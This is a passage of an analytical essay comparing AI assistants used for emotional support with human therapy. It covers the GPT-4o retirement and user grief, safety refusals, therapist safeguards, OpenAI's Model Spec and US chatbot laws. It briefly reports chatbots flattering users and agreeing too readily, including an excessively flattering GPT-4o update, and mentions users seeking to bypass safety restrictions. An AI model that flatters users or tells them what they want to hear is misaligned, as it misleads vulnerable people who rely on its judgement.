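The team also ran an experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, against 8 for those who imagined no change. The option to return to the old version reduced the 51 to 39. People may misjudge how they would feel about a real loss, but the result suggests that offering the old version lessens mourning without eliminating it.

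### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, where GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. If the figure includes people on free accounts, who could not select the model, the share among users who could was higher.

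*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical work. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others objected mainly to having no say. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced", but 52% of these made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest.

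A longer study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covered 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, more than any other reason. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for the company to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% called for access to the model. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and had only begun to check how reliable the classifications were.

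Users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and did not support it. Even if the newer models were just as empathetic, users may have missed GPT-4o's style or disliked starting again with an unfamiliar model.

### Refusals in mid-conversation

Developers train assistants to decline or redirect some conversations, especially about suicide and self-harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) describes a post on the Chinese social network RedNote by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot. An automated safety warning then interrupted the conversation, and the user felt isolated and helpless. Ni and Yang call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning harm from the safety measure itself. They offer this as a hypothesis, and a single anonymous post can't show how often it happens.

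A company can also change the model behind a chatbot in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone confiding in GPT-4o could therefore get a reply from a different model just after disclosing something painful.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and 21 mental health professionals. Both groups rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals averaged 4.07 and the users 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint, even though most of the examples came from people's complaints. Ratings were higher for long-term effects than for short-term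 ones, perhaps because a refusal that hurts at the time may still lead someone to better help.

### How common the grief is

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) looked at why similar changes affect people so differently. They collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums, used a language model to flag 86,551 that might describe the end of a relationship with an AI, and analysed about 800 by hand.

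Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. Those who believed the company had restricted a companion that was still intact often kept trying to rescue it, for instance by moving old conversations to another service. One user described this as a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who believed the companion itself had changed were more likely to look back and grieve. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily, but they may also have been more ready to leave.

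The large numbers in this study don't measure grief. In a random sample of 500 posts, the researchers found 50 (10%) about endings of any kind, including failed payments and users deleting the app. The language model flagged 14% of that sample but 28% of the whole collection, so its total isn't reliable even as a count of endings.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 changes on 19 platforms between 2023 and 2026. Reddit posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts immediately after the changes. Several of these increases were larger when users lost more of the relationship or got less help with the transition. However, except where users had lost the companion completely, the study included only changes with evidence that users had reacted badly. So it can help explain what makes a bad reaction worse, but not how often changes cause one.

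All these studies rely on people who chose to post, and those who barely noticed a change had little reason to. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. People may also exaggerate in public, or keep quiet because they are embarrassed. The posts show that some users grieved, but the share who did could be tiny or substantial. To estimate it, researchers would need to survey a random sample of users before and after a change.

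Kraut and Yang (2026), however, report in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference lasted at least two weeks after they started using AI again. But 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and they knew the break was temporary. A few people could also have missed their assistant badly without changing the average.

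### How therapists end treatment

A therapist normally raises the end of therapy several sessions ahead. The therapist and client review what has changed, plan what the client will do if the problem returns, and talk about how it feels to stop. A client who still needs help gets a referral.

Professional codes require much of this. The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. Before ending, they must offer counselling about the ending and suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the client's actions or an insurer prevent this. They must also plan for interruptions such as their own illness, death or retirement. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code forbids counsellors from abandoning or neglecting clients and requires them to help arrange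 further treatment when necessary.

These duties don't require a therapist to continue treatment indefinitely. A psychologist may stop treating a client who threatens them, and a therapist who calls emergency services for a suicidal client has not abandoned that client. Ni and Yang contrast this intervention with a scripted refusal because the therapist can explain the decision and stay involved.

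Compared with these rules, the companies gave users little:

| Change | Notice | What users got instead | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | A companion that refused sexual conversation | After seven weeks, for those who had joined before February |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Almost none | GPT-5 | Within days, for paying customers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models with settings for warmth and tone | None in ChatGPT for individual users |

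Giving users advance notice probably helps. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, particularly if they were strongly attached.

Referral is harder, because some people use a chatbot when they can't get anything else. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. One had stopped therapy because of the cost, and another could not afford even the reduced rate an online service had offered, so telling them to see a therapist would not have been enough.

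### A proposal for gentler refusals

Ni and Yang propose what they call the Compassionate Completion Standard, which would replace a sudden refusal with a gradual one. The chatbot would explain its safety limits early on, before any crisis. If the user later said something that triggered a limit, the chatbot would:

1. Slow the conversation down and acknowledge the user's distress.
2. Explain in plain language that a safety rule restricts what it can discuss, and ask how that feels.
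3. Offer two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the user trusts or a call to a helpline.
4. Make clear that the limit comes from its design and is not the user's fault.
5. Agree on a next step, check that it suits the user, and leave the way open to return.

Much of this comes from how therapists repair ruptures, including by admitting their part in the problem. The standard would also make refusals easier to understand. But Ni and Yang have not tested it, and it could cause problems. Someone in immediate danger may need a helpline number in the first reply. An invitation to come back and "keep building" could make a user more dependent on the chatbot. One suggested line refers to what is "safe for both of us", which wrongly implies that the program is at risk too.

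### What OpenAI does when it retires a model

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that users keep their old conversations but continue them with a newer model. This is a little like arriving for therapy and finding a new therapist with the old one's notes.

Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else lost it. OpenAI also lets large organisations switch on some older models for a limited period while they adapt (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). These arrangements help organisations whose work depends on a model, but not individuals who are attached to one.

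A replacement may not last long either. In January, OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o.

Software developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. But according to Wu, the company in February removed the version that matched the later ChatGPT model, and the newest fixed version still available in August 2026 dated from November 2024. So even a technically skilled user might not have been able to recover the chatbot they remembered.

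Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that designers of companion apps plan for an ending from the start. In their designs, the companion helps the user review what they have learned, suggests contacting a friend and eventually proposes a clear goodbye. Nobody has tested whether this would help, and it might seem patronising to someone who is content with the companion or has no friend to contact.

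### What the distress says about bonds and power

These cases can be read as evidence that the bond mattered to users. The protests over GPT-4o continued for months, and many people wrote about losing a friend rather than complaining about a product. This supports the view that people can become attached to a program, whether or not it can take part in an alliance.

The grief is weaker evidence that users had followed the chatbot's advice, because people also grieve for things that don't advise them, such as pets. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app or car, but less than a pet.

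The other reading is that the company holds the power in the relationship, because it can change the adviser overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew the update. If Dana had asked about resigning while it was live, what looked like the same assistant might have encouraged her more than it would have a week earlier. She would have trusted it partly because an earlier version had helped her with the email to her manager.

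Companies can also use this power to protect people. OpenAI needed it to undo the flattering update, and Luka removed Replika's sexual feature after a regulator raised concerns about children. But users had no vote in either decision and could not keep the old version.

Users may resent that power and distrust everything the company says, yet still believe the chatbot. One of Xu's students stopped feeling a bond with Wysa when reminded of its developer's motives, but many of the Reddit users blamed the company and saw their companion as its victim. Some asked how to get around the safety restrictions to reach the "real" companion.

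## Safeguards within the relationship: consent, limits, supervision and review

Therapists also have power over people who trust them, and some misuse it. A client's first protection is the therapist's working habits: explaining the method, ending on time, reviewing the goals, regularly measuring progress and taking difficult cases to a colleague. Licensing boards and courts enforce some of these habits, but clients depend mainly on the therapist to keep them. Only the regular measurement of progress has good evidence that it leaves clients better off, and general-purpose assistants rarely have an equivalent.

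### How often therapy does harm

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 5–10% of trial participants end therapy worse off than they began. *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy*, a pilot study in Argentina, cites figures of 10% who get worse and about 30% who do not improve. Therapy did not necessarily cause the decline, since some people would have got worse anyway after a bereavement or a lost job.

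Exploitation is harder to count. The psychologist Kenneth Pope pooled eight national surveys from the 1970s to the 1990s, which 5,148 American therapists answered anonymously. About 4.4% admitted to sex with at least one client (roughly 7% of the men and 1.5% of the women). The later surveys found lower rates, but therapists had a reason to lie in all of them.

An assistant has no such wishes, and it won't keep Dana coming back because it is lonely or needs her fee. But its developer may well earn more if she returns. Researchers do not yet have a comparable rate of harm for assistants. Sharma and colleagues counted Claude conversations with the potential for harm, not people who got worse.

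### Consent to a stated method

The American Psychological Association's code requires psychologists to explain early on what the therapy involves, what it costs and when they would have to break confidentiality. If the method is not yet well established, they must also explain its risks and the alternatives. A client who knows that treatment for a fear of lifts will mean riding in lifts can refuse it, and can notice if the therapist starts doing something else. Researchers have rarely tested whether a good explanation makes clients less deferential, so the case for consent rests mainly on the client's right to choose.

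A document such as OpenAI's Model Spec is the closest thing an assistant has to a stated method. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave." It is far more detailed than a therapist's consent form. According to *our approach to the model spec*, it also contains commitments about how OpenAI trains and deploys its models.

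But people do not consent to a method just because it has been published. Few are likely to read the Spec before they ask for help with an email. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Dana agreed to terms of service for a general-purpose tool when she signed up, and nobody asked for her consent again when she began using it to decide whether to leave her job.

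Some products give users contradictory information. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a character called "Therapist" on Character.AI that claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in CBT, while a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page told users to treat everything it said as fiction. The character had taken part in more than 40 million conversations.

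### Fixed hours and a single role

A therapy session ends at a set time, and the client then has several days to compare what the therapist said with the rest of their life. The therapist also avoids becoming the client's employer, business partner or friend, because a second role could distort the therapist's judgement or make it hard for the client to object.

Little direct evidence supports these limits, and more contact can improve treatment. In a Dutch trial with 200 depressed patients, Bruijniks and colleagues (2020) found that two sessions a week reduced depression more than one session did. The argument for a fixed hour is that it restricts the therapist's influence, and a study of symptoms doesn't test whether it does.

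AI assistants are available at any hour. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a reminder to take a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss the reminder and carry on, and OpenAI gave no evidence in its announcement that it changes how much people use ChatGPT. Dana, who writes for twenty minutes on most evenings, would not see a reminder triggered by one long session.

Microsoft imposed a firmer limit in 2023, when it temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone (Morrin et al., 2026, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*). The cap was a response to the chatbot's behaviour, and a user could presumably have become just as reliant on the chatbot through many short conversations.

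Keeping to a single role is even harder for a product that people like because it does so many things. Dana's assistant listens to her, drafts her emails and can work out how long her savings would last. This is convenient, and a therapist who refused to look at the email might have been less useful to her. But when the assistant does one job well, Dana can come to trust it more in another, as if she took her therapist's view of her marriage more seriously because the therapist had also done her tax return well.

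### Agreeing and reviewing goals

Clients who agree with their therapist about goals tend to do better. Tryon, Birch and Verkuilen found a correlation of 0.24 between goal consensus and outcome in their 2018 meta-analysis of 54 samples. Like other correlations with the alliance, this one doesn't establish cause. It also covers agreement in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of regular reviews.

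A stated goal gives the client a way to judge the therapist. If the two agreed to work on panic attacks and the attacks are as frequent in week ten as in week one, the client has grounds to ask for a change.

An assistant with memory could easily keep a record of goals. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend. But inferring a goal is different from agreeing on one. From Dana's evening messages, an assistant could reasonably infer that she wants to leave. If it asked, she might say that she wants to be able to walk in from the car park without waiting ten minutes. It could ask again a month later, at almost no cost to its developer.

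### Measuring progress

Therapists are poor at noticing when clients are getting worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas et al., 2024) describes a study in which therapists predicted that three of 550 clients would deteriorate, but 40 deteriorated.

Progress feedback is meant to correct this. Clients regularly fill in a standard questionnaire about their symptoms, and the therapist sees the results. In more advanced systems, software compares each client's scores with earlier clients' progress and alerts the therapist if the client is doing much worse than expected. The therapist can then ask what has gone wrong and change the treatment.

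de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Symptoms improved by 0.15 standard deviations more with feedback than without it. In other words, the average patient with feedback did better than about 56% of patients without it, where 50% would mean no difference. Feedback also raised the odds of staying in treatment by a factor of 1.19. If a quarter of patients would otherwise drop out, that would reduce the share to about 22%.

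The effect was about the same (0.17) for patients who were not progressing as expected. According to the 2024 review, the effect for these patients was larger (0.35 to 0.49) when therapists also received tools for working out the problem, such as extra questionnaires about the alliance or motivation. A warning alone may not be enough, and in some research it seems to have demoralised therapists who had no guidance on what to do next.

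Many of these studies use the same questionnaire to give feedback and to measure the final result, so patients who answer it every week may learn what their therapist hopes to see. Studies of patients with very severe problems have found no benefit from feedback and sometimes possible harm. In one study that de Jong and colleagues cite, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback reports, and feedback helped only the patients of those who did.

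An ordinary assistant collects ratings such as a thumbs up, which shows that Dana liked a reply but not that it was good for her. Her therapist would use a questionnaire to ask how she had slept and how often she had felt hopeless, regardless of whether she had enjoyed the session.

An assistant could ask the same questions every fortnight, compare the user's answers with those of thousands of earlier users, and check the resulting score every time. Someone would still have to decide what the assistant should do when the score got worse, and a sycophantic assistant might just offer more comfort. Users would also have to trust the company with a running record of their mental health.

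### Supervision and consultation

In supervision, a therapist describes a case or plays a recording to a senior colleague, who gives advice. The supervisor has no bond with the client to protect and may notice that the therapist has been avoiding a subject. Supervision is usually mandatory for trainees, and experienced therapists often consult colleagues about difficult cases.

The evidence for supervision is surprisingly thin given how widely the profession relies on it. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, found 32 studies but could pool only 13. The table compares their results with those for progress feedback. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the safeguard.

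| Safeguard | Result measured | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress feedback | Patients' symptoms | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Supervision | Patients' symptoms | 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.48 |
| Supervision | Alliance | 0.52 | −0.24 to 1.27 |
| Supervision | Therapists' competence | 0.47 | −0.14 to 1.07 |

The estimates for supervision are larger but much less certain, and none is statistically significant, partly because many trials compared one kind of supervision with another. When the comparison group had no active supervision, supervised therapists had considerably better alliances (1.12, with an interval from 0.21 to 2.03). But that result comes from only four comparisons, and Schreyer and colleagues rate all their evidence as very low certainty.

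Supervision and progress feedback probably work better together. According to *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* (2026), the value of feedback depends partly on whether therapists can discuss it with a knowledgeable supervisor.

Assistants have a real advantage here, because a company can inspect far more than a supervisor can. A supervisor hears about a few cases, mostly from the therapist whose work is in question. Sharma and colleagues' analysis covered 1.5 million conversations. All users of a model are also subject to the same policy, so correcting a fault corrects it for everyone, whereas a thousand therapists would each have to change their habits. (A new fault spreads just as quickly.)

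Such an audit measures how often a problem occurs. It might show that the assistant agrees too readily in one in fifty conversations about work, but nobody would go back to Dana and ask whether her manager is really as hostile as she believes. A supervisor would ask a therapist about the individual client, and the therapist could raise the question at the next session.

Developers could get closer to supervision by having a second model read the conversation as it happens. In one form of supervision for human therapists, a supervisor watches the session live and sends advice to a screen that only the therapist can see. Schreyer and colleagues cite reviews that found this more effective than no supervision and about as effective as other kinds. But a second model might miss the same problems as the first, especially if the same company trained both to please the same people.

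### Feelings on both sides

Clients may react to a therapist as they once reacted to a parent or partner, which therapists call transference. Therapists have such reactions too (countertransference), and many learn to treat them as information. Liz's therapist did this when he noticed how hard he was working to keep the conversation smooth. Without this habit, a therapist who enjoys a client's admiration might prolong the treatment or avoid saying anything unwelcome.

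In a 2018 review, Hayes and colleagues found that clients did slightly worse when therapists showed more countertransference (a correlation of −0.16 in 14 studies) and better when therapists managed it well (0.39 in nine studies). The second figure comes from fewer than 400 people, and therapists who manage their feelings well are probably good at other things too.

An assistant's nearest equivalent is sycophancy, which comes from training rather than personal need. It is more predictable than a therapist's feelings, and a company can measure it, but Dana can't easily see it during a conversation.

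The practitioners who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues objected to phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand", which they called deceptive empathy. One psychologist explained that a therapist might tell a client who couldn't sleep, "I've had some sleepless nights myself". The client learns something true about the therapist, but the same sentence from a chatbot would be false. This is a good reason to stop chatbots from inventing experiences, but a weaker reason to ban "I understand", which many people would take to mean only that the chatbot has followed what they wrote.

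### Returning judgement to the client

The therapist with the thought diary declined to tell the client what to do. Most therapists want clients to leave better able to make their own decisions, and this aim also limits how long the therapist's influence lasts. One common method is Socratic questioning, which helps clients examine a belief for themselves. Braun and colleagues (2015) followed 55 people in cognitive therapy for depression and found that after sessions with more of this questioning, clients tended to improve more by the next session. This is modest evidence that the method relieves depression, but it doesn't show that clients became more independent.

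OpenAI adopted a similar aim in October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The others are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about people who might regret what they ask for, such as help with an angry email. OpenAI wants the model to mention what the person may have overlooked and help them reflect, but warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". With Dana, the model would point out that she mostly writes after bad days, ask what a good week is like, and leave the decision to her.

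OpenAI gives a principled reason for such restraint in its March 2026 explanation of the Spec. It argues that if its own view of what is good for society determined which instructions its models obeyed, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An assistant that overruled Dana for the sake of her independence would also be taking authority over her.

But these values can conflict. If Dana writes, "Don't ask me questions, just tell me", being faithful to her intent means answering, while supporting her agency may mean asking a question. Since OpenAI describes its guidance on agency as a default, she can probably set it aside by asking. A therapy client can ask for the same thing, but the therapist can refuse. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases, and Dana's is surely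 a difficult case.

### Telling a chatbot to act like a therapist

If chatbots lack a therapist's habits, a natural remedy is to write those habits into their instructions. Iftikhar and colleagues spent 18 months observing an attempt to do this. Seven peer counsellors trained in CBT wrote instructions for versions of GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They tested the chatbots in 110 sessions, with themselves as the clients, and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a chatbot replied to messages that real clients had written to human peer counsellors.

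The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation and sorted them into five groups:

- ignoring the user's circumstances
- collaborating poorly
- feigning empathy
- discriminating unfairly
- mishandling crises

The second group is the most relevant to authority. The chatbots wrote long, confident replies that turned the session into a lecture, and they offered solutions before asking for the facts. One psychologist said that collaboration disappears when one party "has the mic for so much of the time". The chatbots could also be far too agreeable. One simulated client believed that her father wished she had never been born, and the chatbot treated this as a painful fact about him. A CBT therapist would have examined the evidence for her belief.

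Culture also mattered when a user was distressed because looking after themselves conflicted with their family's values. The chatbot recommended independence and personal boundaries, which is standard advice in much Western self-help, but the user was worried about their place in the family.

The counsellors could often correct a bad reply because they knew what good therapy looked like. Most users don't know this, so the people who most need a reliable chatbot are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

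Brown University's *New study* (2025) announced that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The research shows what kinds of violation occur, but not how often. The counsellors were looking for faults, so the replies they discussed are not a representative sample. In the simulated sessions, the clients had been answering a person, so the chatbot never had to respond to the effects of its own earlier replies. The models also date from 2024 or before, and newer ones may well do better, although Lee and colleagues' experts made a similar complaint in 2026, that chatbots moved to solutions too quickly.

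### Harm without an unsafe reply

Most safety tests grade a chatbot's replies one at a time, or at the end of a short scripted exchange. Morrin and colleagues, most of whom work in psychiatry, argue that this misses harm that builds up over days or weeks. Someone may sleep less, see fewer people and think about little beyond the conversation, even if every reply would pass. One kind answer to Dana at midnight is harmless, but after thirty such nights she may be exhausted and have stopped telling her husband anything.

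Their article is a viewpoint and contains no new data. Several of their cases involve clearly unsafe replies. In one, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which allegedly gave him instructions. Such cases support the claim that danger can build gradually, but not the claim that it can do so without a single bad reply. The surveys they cite link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

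There is better evidence that conversation length itself matters. In an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In OpenAI's 40-turn tests of replies about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed more stable. Anthropic has published only overall scores from a similar test, so readers can't see whether its models got worse as the conversation went on.

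Even 40 turns is short compared with the hundreds of exchanges in some harmful cases. Longer transcripts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

### What the companies' measures have achieved

In *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI describes working with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reports that, after the update, 65–80% fewer responses in sensitive conversations fell short of its own standards. The company also introduced a test for emotional reliance, which checks whether the model's replies encourage unhealthy dependence on it.

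These results show that a developer can change how its model replies. But we can't tell from a percentage reduction how many bad replies remain, and the results measure the quality of the replies, not the condition of the people who read them. Dana could keep relying on a chatbot after it stopped encouraging her to.

In a trial by Weck and colleagues, described in *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* (2025), some trainee therapists treating people with major depression received ratings of their skills with suggestions for improvement. Their competence rose, but their patients' depression improved no more than other patients' did, and their alliances with patients were no better.

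None of the company measures has yet been shown to leave users better off. Break reminders and the Spec's commitment to human agency lack even the kind of evidence that OpenAI has for its sensitive-conversation update. They may still help, and there is also little direct evidence for most of a therapist's habits.

Morrin and colleagues propose measuring the user as well as the chatbot. After a conversation, researchers would ask users how certain they felt, whether they would still consider evidence against their view and how strongly they wanted to continue. Later, they would ask users how they had slept. Supervised experiments could then compare chatbots that differ in how readily they agree with users or how they end a worrying conversation. The team also wants to link conversations to health records, with users' consent and strict limits on who can see the data.

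## Safeguards from outside: licensing, confidentiality, liability and new laws

A therapist who exploits a client can lose the right to practise, and the client can sue. An assistant has no licence, but its developer can be sued and can face action from consumer protection agencies or under a growing number of chatbot laws. Most of these laws come from American states, which have focused on chatbots sold as therapy or built as companions. A general-purpose assistant that someone confides in often fits neither description.

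### What backs a therapist's conduct

In most of the United States, psychotherapists need a state licence. A board sets the training requirements, hears complaints and can suspend or revoke the licence. Many boards enforce a professional ethics code or similar rules, which require therapists to put the client's interests ahead of their own. For example, these rules forbid a therapist from keeping a client in weekly sessions because the practice needs the fees.

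Clients can also sue for malpractice. They must show that the therapist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused them harm. Causation is often hard to prove because people usually start therapy when they are already unwell.

These protections have gaps. Boards rely heavily on complaints, and a very deferential client like Liz may be the least likely to make one. In the United Kingdom, anyone can use the title "counsellor" or "psychotherapist", although the law reserves "clinical psychologist" for registered practitioners. Anyone can work as a "coach" almost anywhere. Someone who misuses a client's trust under one of these unprotected titles may lose business or membership of a voluntary association and still carry on working.

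### Confidentiality and privilege

Therapists must keep confidential what clients tell them. A legal privilege also lets clients keep those conversations out of most court cases. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man killed by an Illinois police officer wanted the notes from her counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts must protect such notes, because people will not speak freely to a therapist if their words may be used against them.

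Conversations with an assistant have no equivalent privilege. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2025 that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over a user's most sensitive chats, and argued that the law should protect them as it protects therapy. That year, a federal court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted evidence for a copyright suit. In February 2026, the federal judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney–client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's terms allow the company to disclose users' data. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to conversations in which someone uses an assistant as a therapist.

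If Dana resigned and sued her employer, its lawyers could ask for everything she had typed to the chatbot about her manager, including anything that weakened her case. A therapist's notes would usually be protected, though clients can lose that protection by making their own mental health part of the case.

The main American health privacy law applies to health care providers and insurers, and generally does not cover an assistant sold to the public. Human therapy has privacy failures too. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing clients' data with advertisers such as Facebook.

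### The duty to protect

Confidentiality has limits. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. He killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Other states have adopted different versions of the rule, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

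Developers have mostly set their own policies. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but was not reporting users at risk of suicide, out of respect for their privacy. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the company disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier. It had considered telling the police but found no credible or imminent plan.

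A duty like Tarasoff's would be harder to apply to an assistant than to a therapist because an assistant has so many more users. Suppose ten in every million users are planning serious violence. A detector that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,009 people per million, about 1,000 of them harmless. Human reviewers could clear many of the harmless ones, but only by reading the private messages of people who were writing fiction or venting. A therapist makes this judgement about a few dozen people and can ask each of them what they meant.

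### Laws on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, is narrower than the complete ban suggested by the title of the state licensing department's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025). Nobody may offer or advertise therapy in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". The restriction on detection could rule out software that alerts a therapist to signs of withdrawal.

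The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. Read literally, "improve" might cover an assistant that calms Dana down after a bad day. But the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and a developer would probably argue that its assistant is one of these. The confidentiality clause covers only licensed professionals' records and their communications with people seeking therapy.

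The Act also says that accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. This definition applies only when a licensed professional wants to use AI with a recorded or transcribed session, but by the same standard, Dana has not consented to her assistant's role in her life.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from providing AI "specifically programmed" to do the work of a mental health professional, and from suggesting that their AI can do it. It also bars people without a valid credential from using titles such as "therapist" or "counselor" to present themselves as qualified. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can comply by making no such claims. The law seems better suited to a character like "Therapist" on Character.AI, but even there the state would have to show that the company itself claimed the chatbot was a therapist, or knowingly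 caused the chatbot to claim it.

Utah regulates therapy chatbots rather than forbidding them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever the user asks. Its supplier may not sell users' messages or use them to target advertising. The law covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or "a reasonable person would believe", that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A court might decide that it is reasonable to believe this of ChatGPT, since so many people use it for this purpose. Chatbots that only provide scripted exercises are exempt.

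Utah also gives suppliers a defence against accusations of unlicensed or unprofessional practice if they file a safety policy and follow it. The policy must describe how they involve licensed therapists, put users' mental health ahead of "engagement metrics or profit", and test that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

That last test is demanding if a company takes it seriously. The law doesn't require a trial, but suppose a company randomly assigned people to its chatbot or a therapist and wanted to rule out a rate of deterioration more than three percentage points higher with the chatbot. If the two were equally safe, the number needed for an 80% chance of success would be:

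people per group ≈ 12.4 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (margin)²

Here *p* is the share of people who get worse. If that share is 7%, which is within the usual range for therapy, each group would need about 900 people. The Therabot trial had 210 people in total.

### Laws on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, has a much broader definition. A companion chatbot is a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, whatever the company calls it. The law exempts bots used only for things like customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT and Claude for much more than that. Before the governor signed the bill, lawyers at Crowell & Moring warned that it might cover virtual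 assistants.

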